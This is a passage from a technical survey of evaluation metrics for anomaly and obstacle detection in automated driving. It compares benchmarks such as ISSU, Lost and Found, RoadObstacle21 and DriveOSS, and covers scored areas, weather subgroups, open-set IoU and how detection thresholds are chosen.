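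Of two detectors compared on RoadAnomaly21, the one with the lower object average precision missed fewer objects, which only the counts show. As a baseline, Ilyas and colleagues took a detector trained only on known classes and treated all its boxes as unknown objects. It found 445 objects, 26 more than their own method, but its object average precision was 0.024, compared with 0.252 for their method. The baseline also produced 6,772 false alarms, or 68 per image, so few engineers would prefer it.

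A metric like FPR95 is hard to define for object detectors because they may not be able to find 95% of the objects at any threshold. A pixel detector scores every pixel, so a low enough threshold reaches any recall. But an object detector may draw no box around an unknown object, and then no threshold can recover it. Ilyas and colleagues make this point about detectors that only rate boxes they have already drawn. It is useful to know when a detector cannot reach the required recall, and an average would not reveal this.

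As with the region metrics, strict overlap requirements are hard to justify for braking, because braking does not need an exact outline. Nekrasov and colleagues reply that accurate localisation matters for automated driving and robot control. A car does need it to steer around an obstacle through a narrow gap. That need justifies reporting position accuracy separately, but not counting a loose outline as a miss.

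For tiny objects, even the lowest required overlap can be too strict. If a detector predicts the exact shape of an object 2 pixels wide and 5 high but places it one pixel too far to the right, the two areas share 5 of the 15 pixels they cover together. This 33% overlap is too low, so the benchmark counts both a miss and a false alarm. Including objects of 10 pixels is the right choice for early warning, but at that size the score depends mostly on how precise the labels are.

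Counting every animal in a flock separately raises a similar doubt. A detector that finds one sheep out of 40 has missed 39 objects, but the car will brake anyway. Nekrasov and colleagues want separate outlines because each animal may move in its own direction, which planning software has to account for. The flock should count once if the metric is only meant to measure whether the car detects that something is in the way.

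False-alarm counts are also only as reliable as the labels. Streets are full of objects outside the known classes, such as rubbish bins and trailers. If annotators have not labelled them, a detector that correctly finds them is charged with false alarms. Void areas reduce this problem. Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024) also reduce it in *UNCOVER* by counting false alarms only in chosen regions, such as the drivable area. The remaining false alarms are few enough to check by hand. Checking the 471 on RoadObstacle21 would take an afternoon and show how many were real objects.

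### Scoring whole encounters

AIcrowd's 2021 *Airborne Object Tracking Challenge*, an evaluation from aviation, avoids several of these problems. Participants had to detect other aircraft in video from a single camera on board an aircraft, so that a drone could avoid a collision. The dataset contains 164 hours of flight at 10 images a second. On average, an airborne object covers 0.01% of the image, and some cover only 4 pixels.

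The unit of scoring is an encounter, a period in which a particular aircraft is visible and within a set range. An encounter counts as detected if the system tracks the aircraft for at least three seconds, and does so before the aircraft comes within 300 metres or during the first three seconds of the encounter. A detector can therefore miss many frames without penalty, but a detection that comes too late does not count.

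A track of false alarms counts once, however long it lasts, because only the first alarm is likely to trigger a manoeuvre. Systems with more than 0.5 false alarms an hour were ineligible for the ranking, and the rest were ranked by the share of encounters they detected. The organisers set such a low limit because an unnecessary manoeuvre takes the drone off its planned route and could lead to new encounters.

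Before measuring the overlap of a very small object, the software enlarges both the true and the predicted box to a minimum area, so a one-pixel error no longer decides the result. Detections with an intermediate overlap, and detections of aircraft that were not part of a planned encounter, count as neither hits nor false alarms.

A second ranking scored single images, with a limit of 0.0005 false positives per image. At 10 images a second, that is 18 an hour, or 36 times the limit for tracks. The table compares four of the systems that appear in both of the final unrated rankings that AIcrowd published:

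| Submission | Aircraft detected, per image | False positives per hour, from the rate per image | Encounters detected | False tracks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153579 | 85.2% | 1.4 | 91.3% | 0.23 |
| 153438 | 80.3% | 13.2 | 83.5% | 0.46 |
| 153739 | 80.8% | 33.4 | 84.5% | 0.53 |
| 147586 | 41.2% | 6.0 | 43.7% | 0.30 |

Counting false alarms by track instead of by image reduces their number by a factor of 6 for the first system and 63 for the third. Submission 153739 has 2.5 times as many false positives per image as 153438, but only a sixth more false tracks. No fixed factor converts the per-image rate into a track rate, so an hourly rate has to come from continuous video.

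The published rates are consistent with a test of 103 encounters over about 13.1 hours. In a test of that length, a submission can raise at most six false alarms and stay within the limit. Submission 153438 raised six and qualified. Submission 153739 detected one more encounter but did not qualify because it raised seven false alarms.

The challenge compares recall at a fixed level of false alarms. A system that must miss almost nothing should instead be required to detect a minimum share of encounters, and the systems that qualify should then be compared by false alarms per hour. With a minimum of 90%, only two submissions would qualify. Submission 153579, with three false alarms and nine missed encounters, would rank ahead of the other, with four false alarms and five missed encounters. With a minimum of 95%, only the second would qualify.

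On a road, an encounter would be the approach to one obstacle or one group of obstacles, which the detector would have to report while the car still had room to stop. Three seconds of tracking would be too long, since a car at 100 km/h covers 83 metres in that time. Staff would count false alarms in separate recordings of ordinary driving, checking each alarm by hand. Ramos and colleagues reported one every 2 km, and at that rate 100 hours of driving at 50 km/h would produce 2,500 alarms to check.

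## How labels, scored area and recording conditions change the result

A flagged pixel counts as a false alarm only if it is labelled as ordinary. Annotators decide which objects are anomalies, which areas are ordinary and which pixels to exclude from scoring. These decisions can change a detector's scores more than a new detection method does, as can the training images, the camera and the lighting.

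### What void labels and the region of interest remove

A void pixel is left out of all four counts, so flagging it is not a false positive and ignoring it is not a miss. A region of interest excludes pixels on a larger scale, because every pixel outside it becomes void.

*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit rule for labelling anomalies in its test set, ComsAmy. An object is an anomaly if it falls outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, lies in the driving area or could move into it, and is large or heavy enough to affect the car in a collision. An object outside those classes that fails either of the other two conditions, such as a billboard beside the road or a twig on it, is labelled void.

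ISSU also labels foreign objects as void if they are common in its scenes, such as auto-rickshaws. This is reasonable, because an object that appears on most streets is not really an anomaly. But a car must still avoid hitting auto-rickshaws, and the benchmark does not record whether the detector missed one.

The share of void pixels differs widely between test sets. It is about 4% in RoadAnomaly21, 8% in ISSU's single images, 19% in FS Lost & Found and 61% in RoadObstacle21, based on the pixel shares that Laskar and colleagues list.

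Training data contain void pixels too. According to *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), these include movable rubbish bins, luggage, animals and chairs, but also ground that is hard to classify, such as areas shared by cars and pedestrians. Some early detectors used void pixels as examples of unknown objects, although ambiguous ground is a poor example of lost cargo. Lis and colleagues tested one of these detectors on the road area of FS Lost & Found and measured an average precision of only 0.047.

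Laser benchmarks also limit the scored area by distance. The evaluation of *ReinSeg* on STU counts only points between 2.5 and 50 metres from the sensor. A car at 100 km/h covers 50 metres in 1.8 seconds, so the limit excludes obstacles that a fast car would need to detect. It probably also makes the results look better. *DenseHybrid* (Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić, 2022) reports that camera-based detectors did worse at longer distances on Lost and Found. Between the 5 to 10 metre range and the 45 to 50 metre range, FPR95 rose from 0.2% to 29.9% for SynBoost and from 0.3% to 6.3% for the DenseHybrid detector.

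### One pallet with two labels

Pinggera and colleagues outlined the obstacles in Lost and Found precisely but marked the free road only coarsely. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a dataset survey, notes that the free area is a quadrilateral starting at the tip of the emblem on the car's bonnet. It does not follow the true edges of the drivable surface. Road outside the quadrilateral is not scored, so false alarms there are not counted.

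Objects beside the road are not labelled as obstacles. Lis and colleagues show a wooden pallet that is an obstacle when it lies in front of the car but background when it leans against a wall. Rubbish bins, fences and poles away from the centre are also background.

Scoring the whole image with these labels would count several thousand false positives against a detector that correctly recognised the pallet by the wall as foreign. Lis and colleagues therefore count errors only in the free area. In their own dataset, the region of interest also excludes small areas that are neither obstacle nor clearly road, such as the hole under a basket's handle.

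### ISSU and its four protocols

ISSU labels both the known classes and the anomalies, so the same images can be scored in several ways. Laskar and colleagues define four protocols:

- Road obstacles: the ordinary pixels are those of the road, and everything else except the anomalies is void.
- Road anomalies: all pixels of the 19 known classes count as ordinary.
- Open set: the model must name the known classes correctly and also mark the anomalies.
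- Closed set: the anomalies are void, and only the recognition of known classes counts.

The first protocol measures whether a detector can separate unknown objects from road surface. Its name is slightly misleading because a pedestrian or a car in the lane is also an obstacle, but it belongs to a known class and is void here.

Seven annotators trained until they agreed with the Cityscapes labels on 95% of the pixels, then spent two months labelling. Indian roads often have unclear edges, so the annotators labelled drivable ground beside the road as road. Traffic cones and short poles count as anomalies. The evaluation ignores anomalies smaller than 7 by 7 pixels, which protects the scores from labelling noise but also excludes the most distant objects.

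ISSU's training images and single test images come from the same collections. Laskar and colleagues put images with anomalies into the test set and the others into the training set, so a model trained on ISSU has seen similar streets but not the anomalies. The video part comes from a consumer dashboard camera with lower image quality. It has 103 clips averaging 8.5 seconds, and the annotators labelled about ten frames in each.

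### The same detector on the road and in the whole scene

For PixOOD, the change of protocol matters more than any difference between detectors. The table gives average precision, then FPR95, on the single images for models trained on ISSU. RbA flags regions that don't match any of the network's known classes, and UNO adds an extra class for unfamiliar objects. "Outlier data" are additional training images containing unfamiliar objects. The figures for SAFe come from *SAFe*.

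| Detector | Whole scene | Road only |
|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 0.203, 39.4% | 0.931, 4.3% |
| RbA without outlier data | 0.757, 73.4% | 0.927, 77.5% |
| UNO | 0.714, 3.0% | 0.940, 1.2% |
| SAFe | 0.588, 17.7% | 0.958, 1.5% |

Both protocols contain the same anomaly pixels with the same scores, so the threshold at 95% recall is the same and PixOOD marks the same pixels. The protocols differ only in which ordinary pixels they count. In the whole scene, PixOOD's false positives cover 39.4% of the ordinary pixels, or about 35% of the image. On the road, they cover 4.3% of the surface. Even if road filled half of every image, about 94% of the false positives would be off the road.

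Laskar and colleagues attribute this to PixOOD scoring small patches separately, without modelling what forms an object. It therefore gives high scores to many random places in a cluttered street, but to fewer on a road surface.

Leaving ordinary pixels out of the scoring can only raise average precision or leave it unchanged, because no anomaly pixel can drop in the ranking. FPR95 can rise or fall. For RbA without outlier data, FPR95 rises from 73.4% to 77.5% because the detector flags a larger share of the road than of the remaining scene, while average precision rises from 0.757 to 0.927.

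Image resynthesis, an older detector, shows a similar jump on FS Lost & Found. Grcić and colleagues list an average precision of 0.057 and an FPR95 of 48.1% on the benchmark's usual area, while Lis and colleagues list 0.670 and 6.0% for the road alone. The scored area may not be the only difference, though. In the same two tables, the average precision of the detector trained on void pixels falls from 0.103 to 0.047, and removing ordinary pixels alone could not lower it.

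Which detector scores higher also depends on the size of the anomalies. Laskar and colleagues divided them into four size groups and computed a region F1 for each. PixOOD scores 0.224 in the smallest group and 0.203 in the largest, while RbA with outlier data rises from 0.119 to 0.699. A car that needs early warning of small objects would therefore call for a different detector than one that must recognise a whole heap of sand. However, these four values cannot include all false alarms, because PixOOD's F1 over the whole scene, with all sizes combined, is only 0.019.

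Laskar and colleagues found that pixel average precision and region F1 rose and fell together across all the detectors they tested, with an *R*² of 0.84 on one test part and 0.86 on the other. They suggest that the mix of anomaly sizes in ISSU explains this. However, the detectors also range from very weak to very strong, and almost any two metrics would agree across such a range. Region metrics may therefore still be needed to choose between two good detectors.

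### New streets and a cheaper camera

Developers rarely have labelled training images from every country where a car will drive. To measure how this affects detection, Laskar and colleagues trained the same detectors on Cityscapes, which shows European streets, and tested them on ISSU. They also tested the ISSU-trained models on the dashboard videos. The table gives FPR95 for the whole scene and then for the road alone.

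| Detector | Trained on ISSU, single images | Trained on Cityscapes, single images | Trained on ISSU, dashboard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 3.0%, 1.2% | 92.9%, 90.8% | 89.7%, 92.3% |
| RbA with outlier data | 3.9%, 1.7% | 80.7%, 68.9% | 29.4%, 33.7% |
| PixOOD | 39.4%, 4.3% | 73.7%, 5.1% | 56.5%, 10.1% |
| SAFe | 17.7%, 1.5% | 16.9%, 1.7% | 19.0%, 4.4% |

UNO's false positive rate at 95% recall rises from 3.0% to 92.9% when it is trained on Cityscapes instead of ISSU. The Cityscapes-trained version still detects many anomalies: at a false positive rate of 5%, it finds 79% of the anomaly pixels, compared with 97% for the ISSU-trained version. Its recall reaches about 80% before the false positive rate reaches 15%, then stays flat until the detector has flagged most of the image.

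About a fifth of the anomaly pixels therefore score lower than most of the ordinary scene. Laskar and colleagues inspected images and found that these pixels include whole objects as well as parts of objects. This is a failure for a system that must miss almost nothing, but a more specific one than the 92.9% figure alone would indicate, because UNO still recognises most anomalies in a new country. Lowering the threshold will not help with the others, but a second sensor or a different kind of detector might.

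PixOOD and SAFe are much more stable on the road than UNO and RbA, probably because they use large networks trained on general images and leave them unchanged, whereas UNO and RbA adapt theirs to the driving data. Laskar and colleagues add that road surfaces look alike across countries, so a detector that judges small patches has less to relearn on the road.

A developer who needs high recall would choose the wrong model here by comparing average precision. Among the Cityscapes-trained models scored on the whole scene, UNO has a higher average precision than SAFe (0.555 against 0.321), but at 95% recall it flags 92.9% of the ordinary pixels, while SAFe flags 16.9%.

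The last column of the table does not isolate the effect of the camera, because the videos also come from other drives and 24% of their labelled frames show low light, compared with 13% of the single images. Light does not explain the whole gap, since RbA with outlier data has an FPR95 of 3.4% on the daytime single images and 23.0% on the daytime video frames. The rest may come from the camera, the places or the objects.

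### Why one dark subgroup can decide the pooled result

ISSU's low-light group contains 132 of the 980 single images, taken at night, at dawn, in rain or in fog. The table shows FPR95 for daytime, low-light and all images, along with the share of anomaly pixels found at a false positive rate of 5%. EAM, like RbA, scores whole regions. None of the three detectors used outlier data.

| Detector | Day | Low light | All images | Anomaly pixels found at 5% |
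|---|---|---|---|---|
| RbA | 5.6% | 97.4% | 73.4% | 93.6% |
| Pebal | 6.4% | 89.3% | 9.2% | 93.3% |
| EAM | 5.1% | 95.6% | 5.9% | 94.4% |

RbA's FPR95 for all images is far closer to its low-light result than to its daylight result, although 87% of the images were taken in daylight. This is because FPR95 uses one threshold for all images, and the hardest anomaly pixels determine how low that threshold must be.

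Suppose that of 1,000 anomaly pixels, 865 are in daylight images and 135 in low-light images, in proportion to the number of images of each kind. A detector that finds every daylight pixel still needs 85 of the low-light pixels to reach 950, or 95% recall. If only 80 of the 135 stand out from their surroundings, the threshold has to drop until the detector finds five more, which may mean flagging nearly everything in a dark image.

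The same low threshold then applies to the daylight images. If ordinary pixels are spread evenly over the images, low light can contribute at most 13.5 percentage points to RbA's 73.4%. At least about 60 points must then come from daylight, which means the detector flags at least 69% of the ordinary pixels there. When the threshold is set on the daylight images alone, it flags only 5.6% of them.

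EAM has nearly the same two subgroup results as RbA, yet its pooled FPR95 is 5.9%. In the example, EAM would be a detector that makes 90 of the 135 dark pixels stand out. The total then passes 950, so the 45 lost pixels have no effect. The dark images dominate the pooled result if they lose more anomaly pixels than remain in the 5% allowance after subtracting those lost by day, and otherwise they don't affect it.

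The second case is more dangerous. A developer who saw RbA's 73.4% would look for the cause, but one who saw only EAM's 5.9% would have no reason to suspect that the detector fails at night. A pooled figure therefore cannot replace separate results for each condition. The low-light column also shows that using a different threshold after dark would not fix either detector at 95% recall.

The published table repeats a few values that are unlikely to be equal, so small differences between these subgroup results may not be reliable. The difference between 5.6% and 97.4% is too large for these possible errors to matter.

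### Snow, rain and fog

Lis and colleagues recorded 105 frames in daylight and 55 during a snowfall. They compared their inpainting detector with an outlier detection head, an extra network output trained on street images with foreign patches pasted in. The table gives average precision and then FPR95 on the true road area.

| Detector | Daylight | Snowfall | All frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road inpainting | 0.854, 1.8% | 0.546, 11.1% | 0.812, 3.6% |
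| Outlier detection head | 0.708, 0.9% | 0.007, 54.0% | 0.304, 5.0% |

The head has the lower FPR95 by day but practically stops working in snow. This failure is not apparent from its pooled FPR95 of 5.0%, but its pooled average precision falls by more than half. Falling snowflakes can trigger false alarms with very high scores, which lower precision at every rank below them and so reduce average precision. Average precision therefore gives the better warning here, although it is usually a weaker guide than FPR95 to performance at high recall.

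Developers who judge changes by a pooled score can also accept one that makes detection worse in a particular condition. Lis and colleagues added noise to their training images so that the detector would tolerate rough road surfaces. With the predicted road area as input, the noise lowered FPR95 from 11.3% to 3.7% over all frames and from 14.8% to 2.3% by day, but raised it from 3.8% to 10.8% in snow.

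Xia and colleagues collected 250 images in clear weather and 218 in bad weather. For RPL, a detector with an extra module trained on pasted objects, average precision fell from 0.654 in clear weather to 0.497 in bad weather, and FPR95 rose from 43.6% to 61.4%. The detectors performed worst in sandstorms, blizzards and rain, and fairly well at night and in frost and fog.

*ClimaOoD* (2025), which uses generated images, instead reports its largest losses in darkness, with average precision dropping by 3 to 5 points in tunnels and at night. ISSU's low-light results are also poor, but that group mixes night with rain and fog.

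The three sets may disagree because their images differ in more than weather. Xia and colleagues took theirs from the internet, so the animals, landscapes and object sizes also vary from one kind of weather to another. The 218 bad-weather images cover six kinds of weather, an average of 36 each, so a few large or well-hidden objects could change the order. Isolating the effect of weather would require recording the same object on the same road in different conditions. Generated images make this easy, but a network may react differently to generated rain than to drops on a lens.

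### Open-set IoU

An anomaly detector can also damage the rest of the car's perception. If it flags half of the road, the planning software no longer knows that this half is road. Grcić and colleagues proposed open-set IoU to measure this damage. The calculation has four steps:

1. Set the threshold where the detector reaches 95% recall of anomaly pixels.
2. Replace the predicted class with "anomaly" wherever the score is above the threshold.
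3. For each known class, divide the correctly labelled pixels by the sum of these pixels, the false positives and the false negatives of that class, including mix-ups with "anomaly".
4. Average the result over the known classes.

Suppose a scene has 1,000 road pixels. The model labels 950 of them as road and the other 50 as sidewalk, and it also labels 50 sidewalk pixels as road. Without anomalies, the IoU of the road class is 950 / (950 + 50 + 50) = 0.90. Suppose the scene also contains a pallet of 100 pixels, all of which the model labels as road. The anomaly detector flags 95 of them, along with 200 road pixels that the model had labeled correctly. This leaves 750 road pixels labeled correctly and 250 missed, while 50 sidewalk pixels and 5 pallet pixels are wrongly labeled as road. The open-set IoU of the road class is therefore 750 / (750 + 250 + 55) = 0.71.

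The average excludes the anomaly class so that a perfect detector gives the same value as the closed-set test. Any drop below the closed-set value is then caused by the detector's errors.

When UNO is trained on Cityscapes, its IoU falls from 0.681 in the closed-set test to 0.120 in the open-set test at 95% recall. It falls this far because, at that recall, the detector flags 92.9% of ordinary pixels as anomalies (its FPR95), and those pixels lose their predicted class. At a false positive rate of 5%, the open-set IoU is 0.656, but the detector misses 21% of the anomaly pixels. When UNO is trained on ISSU instead, IoU falls from 0.737 in the closed-set test to 0.684 at 95% recall.

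Laskar and colleagues warn that a detector can avoid any drop in IoU by flagging nothing. A small drop would remain, because missed anomaly pixels still count as errors for whatever class they receive, but it is barely noticeable when anomalies cover about 2% of the pixels. Open-set IoU is therefore informative only when reported with the recall at which it was measured.

Good recognition of known classes does not predict a good open-set result. Grcić and colleagues compared their detector with an older one on StreetHazards, a dataset of computer-generated street scenes. The older detector had a higher closed-set IoU, 0.666 against 0.630, but its IoU fell to 0.339 in the open-set test, while theirs fell to 0.458.

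The IoU metric gives every class the same weight, whatever its area, so it can rank methods in the opposite order to FPR95. At 95% recall on ISSU's single images, SAFe flags 17.7% of the ordinary pixels and PixOOD flags 39.4%. Yet SAFe's IoU falls further, from 0.645 to 0.237, while PixOOD's falls from 0.658 to 0.478. Because SAFe suppresses alarms on five background classes, its false alarms probably fall on the other 14, such as people, poles and traffic signs. Many of these classes cover few pixels, so a modest number of errors can erase them. FPR95 counts a false alarm on a pedestrian pixel the same as one on a sky pixel, although losing the pedestrians from the map would be more serious than losing part of the sky.

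### Real-time PixOOD, the full frame and railways

de Martino and colleagues argue that road-only scoring is too optimistic because a detector in a real vehicle processes the whole image. Their version of PixOOD for small onboard computers has a target of 25 images a second. The original ran at about 4 on their test device, mainly because one stage of the scoring used the slower main processor. They moved that stage to the graphics chip and replaced most of its arithmetic with tables computed in advance. The new version processes 75 images a second at a width of 640 pixels.

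Scoring Lost and Found on the full frame instead of only the road lowered average precision from 0.875 to 0.002 and raised FPR95 from 1.8% to 70.5%. In the full frame, every pixel without an obstacle label counts as ordinary. Obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels in this test set, so random scores would reach an average precision of about 0.001.

De Martino and colleagues chose Lost and Found for this test because they considered its labels complete. However, the pallet against the wall is unlabelled, and some of the false positives must be correct detections of unlabelled objects. These objects cannot be the main cause of the false positives, because the detector flags most of the surroundings at 95% recall, and pallets and bins do not fill that much of a street scene.

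The size of the collapse may still be specific to this test. FS Lost & Found, which relabels some of the same recordings, scores about 81% of each image. *SAFe* lists an average precision of 0.406 and an FPR95 of 8.9% for PixOOD on that benchmark's validation images. PixOOD can therefore reach an FPR95 far below 70.5% when most of the scene is scored. The comparison doesn't show why, because that version of PixOOD used a larger network and the frames and obstacles also differ.

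For railways, de Martino and colleagues used *OSDaR-AR* (2026), a dataset that inserts virtual obstacles into real recordings from trains. Each of six objects (a person, a rock, a fallen tree, a cow, a horse and an Indian elephant) appears in the same three 100-frame sequences, so the 1,800 frames show just three different railway scenes. Only the inserted object counts as positive, and everything else in the frame counts as ordinary.

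The researchers trained PixOOD on railway images and tested it with two underlying networks, DINOv2 and DINOv3, at three image widths. The table gives average precision and then FPR95.

| Image width | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,792 pixels | 0.436, 30.1% | 0.568, 29.8% |
| 896 pixels | 0.468, 31.6% | 0.249, 45.6% |
| 640 pixels | 0.395, 37.4% | 0.106, 56.4% |

De Martino and colleagues attribute DINOv3's decline to its larger patches, which are 16 pixels across instead of 14. Patch size cannot be the whole explanation, because DINOv3 at a width of 896 pixels divides the image into 56 columns of patches, yet its average precision is much lower than that of DINOv2 at 640 pixels, which has only 45 columns.

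With DINOv2 at 640 pixels, PixOOD processes 75 images a second and flags 37.4% of ordinary pixels at 95% recall. At 896 pixels, it processes 35 images a second and flags 31.6%. The study shows that PixOOD can run fast enough for use on a train, but not that its alarms are reliable enough to act on.

### Road only or full frame?

The argument for scoring only the road is based on how a car plans its path. Lis and colleagues argue that the software first finds the drivable area and then stays inside it, so a strange object on a balcony is irrelevant. A false alarm on a house front need not make the car brake either. It is also easier to label objects completely on the road, as in the pallet example.

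This argument assumes that the road area is known. Most benchmarks take it from the annotators, whereas a car has to predict it. Lis and colleagues tested both on FS Lost & Found. Their detector's FPR95 was 1.0% with the true road area and 99.1% with the predicted one. The road model had left out parts of the drivable surface, so the detector did not search them and could not detect the obstacle pixels there, which made up more than 5% of the total.

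They reply that the car is still safe, since it will not drive where its software detects no road. That is a good answer for this error, so 99.1% overstates the danger. But the road model sometimes makes the opposite error and includes a strip of pavement or a wall. The planning software may then use that area, and a benchmark limited to the true road never tests the detector there.

Another argument for scoring the full frame is that hazards do not always start on the road. A cow on the verge may be in the lane two seconds later. ISSU includes anomalies within 2 metres of the road for this reason, and ComsAmy includes objects that could move into the driving area. Scoring the road and a strip beside it seems a better compromise than scoring the full frame, which penalises the detector for flagging odd-looking shop signs and needs labels that almost no dataset has.

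When a system must miss almost nothing, misses and false alarms should be scored over different areas. Misses should count wherever an object could get in the vehicle's way, including the verge. An obstacle should count as found if the software either flags it or marks its location as not drivable. False alarms should count wherever the vehicle's own road model marks the area as drivable, even if the model is wrong, because those are the alarms that would make the vehicle brake.

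## Choosing the threshold before the test

FPR95 uses a threshold chosen with the test labels, but a car's detection threshold must be set before the car encounters an unknown object. FPR95 does not measure whether a threshold chosen in advance would reach 95% recall.

### One threshold on three test sets

Suppose a detector's scores for ordinary pixels follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Its scores for the anomaly pixels in a development set follow a curve of the same shape and width, but with a mean of 3. A threshold of 1.36 catches 95% of these anomaly pixels and flags 8.8% of the ordinary ones. An engineer keeps this threshold for two new test sets. In one, the objects look more like the road, so their mean score is 2. In the other, a different camera lowers every score by 1.

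| Test set | FPR95, with its own threshold | Recall at 1.36 | False positive rate at 1.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development set | 8.8% | 95% | 8.8% |
| Objects that look more like road | 36% | 74% | 8.8% |
| All scores lower by 1 | 8.8% | 74% | 0.9% |

On the set with less conspicuous objects, a car with the fixed threshold would miss five times as many anomaly pixels as before, with no more false alarms. FPR95 rises to 36% on this set, which could be mistaken for a problem with false alarms. With the different camera, FPR95 does not change, and neither would average precision or AUROC, because the ranking of the pixels is the same. Only the recall at the fixed threshold shows that the detector now misses a quarter of the anomaly pixels.

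### ODIN and SNGP at a fixed threshold

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ran this kind of test on whole images, using two detectors trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. The first, ODIN, bases its score on the highest class probability. The second, SNGP, uses a network designed to preserve distances between images, so that unfamiliar images stay far from the training data.

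The detectors were tested at two thresholds, each kept the same for all the unknown test sets. The first flags 5% of the normal images, so setting it requires no anomalies. The second is set using a separate set of unknown images, CIFAR100, at the point where the detector flags normal images as often as it misses unknown ones. The table gives the share of unknown images that each detector missed.

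| Unknown images | ODIN, 5% threshold | ODIN, CIFAR100 threshold | SNGP, 5% threshold | SNGP, CIFAR100 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed objects (tiny ImageNet) | 4.3% | 0.5% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 11.4% | 1.9% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 50.9% | 17.0% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

With the 5% threshold, ODIN finds 96% of the mixed objects but misses half of the house numbers, so testing it only on mixed objects would overestimate its recall on house numbers. SNGP does worst on the mixed objects, so which anomalies are hardest to detect also depends on the detector.

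The CIFAR100 threshold gives much higher recall, but ODIN then flags 19.6% of the normal images and SNGP flags 16.2%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose CIFAR100 because its images resemble the training images more than those in the other sets do. Such anomalies are hard to detect, which lowers the threshold. For a system that must miss almost nothing, difficult development anomalies are safer than typical ones, though ODIN still misses 17.0% of the house numbers, close to the 19.6% it misses on CIFAR100 itself.

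### The area under the threshold curve

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also propose a metric, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), for how sensitive a detector is to the choice of threshold. For scores between 0 and 1, they plot the false positive rate and the miss rate against the threshold, then average the areas under the two curves. The AUTC is 0 for a detector that gives every normal image a score of 0 and every anomaly a score of 1, and 0.5 for one that cannot tell them apart.

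The area under the false positive curve equals the mean score of the normal images, and the area under the miss curve equals 1 minus the mean score of the anomalies. Hence

AUTC = (1 − gap) / 2

where the gap is the mean anomaly score minus the mean normal score. ODIN's mean scores are 0.45 for normal images and 0.65 for house numbers. SNGP's are 0.03 and 0.66, which leaves far more room between the two groups for a threshold.

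However, a large gap between the means does not guarantee high recall. On the mixed objects, SNGP has a better AUTC than ODIN (0.26 against 0.34), but it misses more than three times as many images at the 5% threshold. AUTC can therefore rank the wrong detector first when misses matter most.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC gives misses and false alarms equal weight, so they recommend reporting the two areas separately or weighting them by severity. They also acknowledge that it rewards extreme scores, which may conflict with making each score a realistic probability, and that it depends on the scale of the scores. For example, if every known input scores 0.4 and every unknown input scores 0.8, AUTC is 0.30. Squaring every score changes it to 0.26, although the ranking and every possible decision stay the same. They advise reporting the error rates at one threshold alongside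 AUTC, and using that same threshold for all unknown test sets.

### Thresholds from ordinary data

The simplest remedy is to record ordinary roads, decide how many false alarms are tolerable and set the threshold accordingly. This controls the false alarm rate on similar roads. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which sets a robot controller's alarm threshold this way, notes that its guarantee covers only familiar data. Controlling the false alarm rate does not guarantee any particular recall, as ODIN's results show.

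The control over false alarms fails when the ordinary scenes change, for example with new streets or a cheaper camera, as in the ISSU results. Staff can notice this failure on a road without obstacles, where every alarm is false. They can count the alarms without labelling any pixels and adjust the threshold. A fall in recall is harder to notice, because nobody learns of a missed object unless another sensor finds it or the car hits it.

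Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested such a threshold with a monitor they trained to reject images in which the object detector YOLOv8 has probably missed a person. They set the threshold so that the monitor wrongly rejected 5% of the safe images in a validation set of ordinary photographs, then applied it without changing it to six unfamiliar kinds of image. The table gives the share of people that YOLOv8 found, first in all images and then in those the monitor accepted.

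| Images | All images | Accepted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 64.3% | 84.5% |
| Rain, snow and fog | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Cartoons | 13.2% | 19.3% |
| Average of the six unfamiliar kinds | 29.1% | 34.2% |

The monitor cuts the share of overlooked people by 57% on ordinary photographs. The reduction is 16% in bad weather, the closest of these cases to driving, and averages only 7% over the six kinds of images. The paper's conclusion claims 85% recall on unfamiliar images too, but its results contradict this.

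A simpler monitor, which measures the distance to the nearest training images, hardly helps on ordinary photographs, where recall among the images it accepts is 65.1%. On the unfamiliar photographs, its recall is 32.8%, close to the new method's 34.2%. The new method's large advantage on familiar data therefore mostly disappears on unfamiliar data, where a monitor is most needed. These figures also depend on how many images each monitor accepts, since a monitor that accepted only one easy image could score 100%.

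### Thresholds from other anomalies

For each detector, the *DriveOSS* benchmark finds the threshold that catches 95% of the labelled anomaly points in 17 validation sequences. It then applies this threshold unchanged to 16 test sequences from other places.

This is fairer than finding the threshold on the test scans. It gives about 95% recall on new data if the new objects and conditions resemble those in the validation set. A change in the mix of conditions alone can alter recall. Snow scenes contain only 3.5% of the anomaly points in the validation sequences, so a detector could miss every one of them and still reach 95% recall. In the test sequences, their share is 7.8%, so the same detector's recall would be about 91% if it stayed the same in all other conditions.

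At the fixed threshold, the benchmark reports open-set IoU and a separate IoU for the anomaly class. LIDO, the best detector by both measures, has an anomaly IoU of 1.07%, which implies roughly 90 false alarms for each correctly flagged point if recall is high. Whether recall stayed near 95% cannot be inferred from such a low IoU, because IoU combines the misses with a far larger number of false alarms. Recall on the test scans would be the most direct check of the threshold.

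LIDO's mean IoU on the known classes falls from 41.0% without the anomaly detector to 23.0% with it. Mask4Former3D with the RbA score has the highest average precision of all the tested combinations, but its FPR95 is 100% on both the validation and the test sequences. If the detector flagged every point, mean IoU would be 0, but it is 9.6%. This may be because DriveOSS flags only points with scores strictly above the threshold, so points exactly at the threshold keep their class. If more than 5% of the anomaly points share the lowest score, recall at this threshold is below 95% even on the validation set.

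### When no threshold works

Choosing a better threshold helps only if the detector ranks most errors or anomalies above the ordinary pixels. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, tested this on three segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. They rejected pixels whose class outputs were unusual for the predicted class, aiming to keep at least half of the pixels while limiting the error (1 minus IoU) in the kept pixels to 15%.

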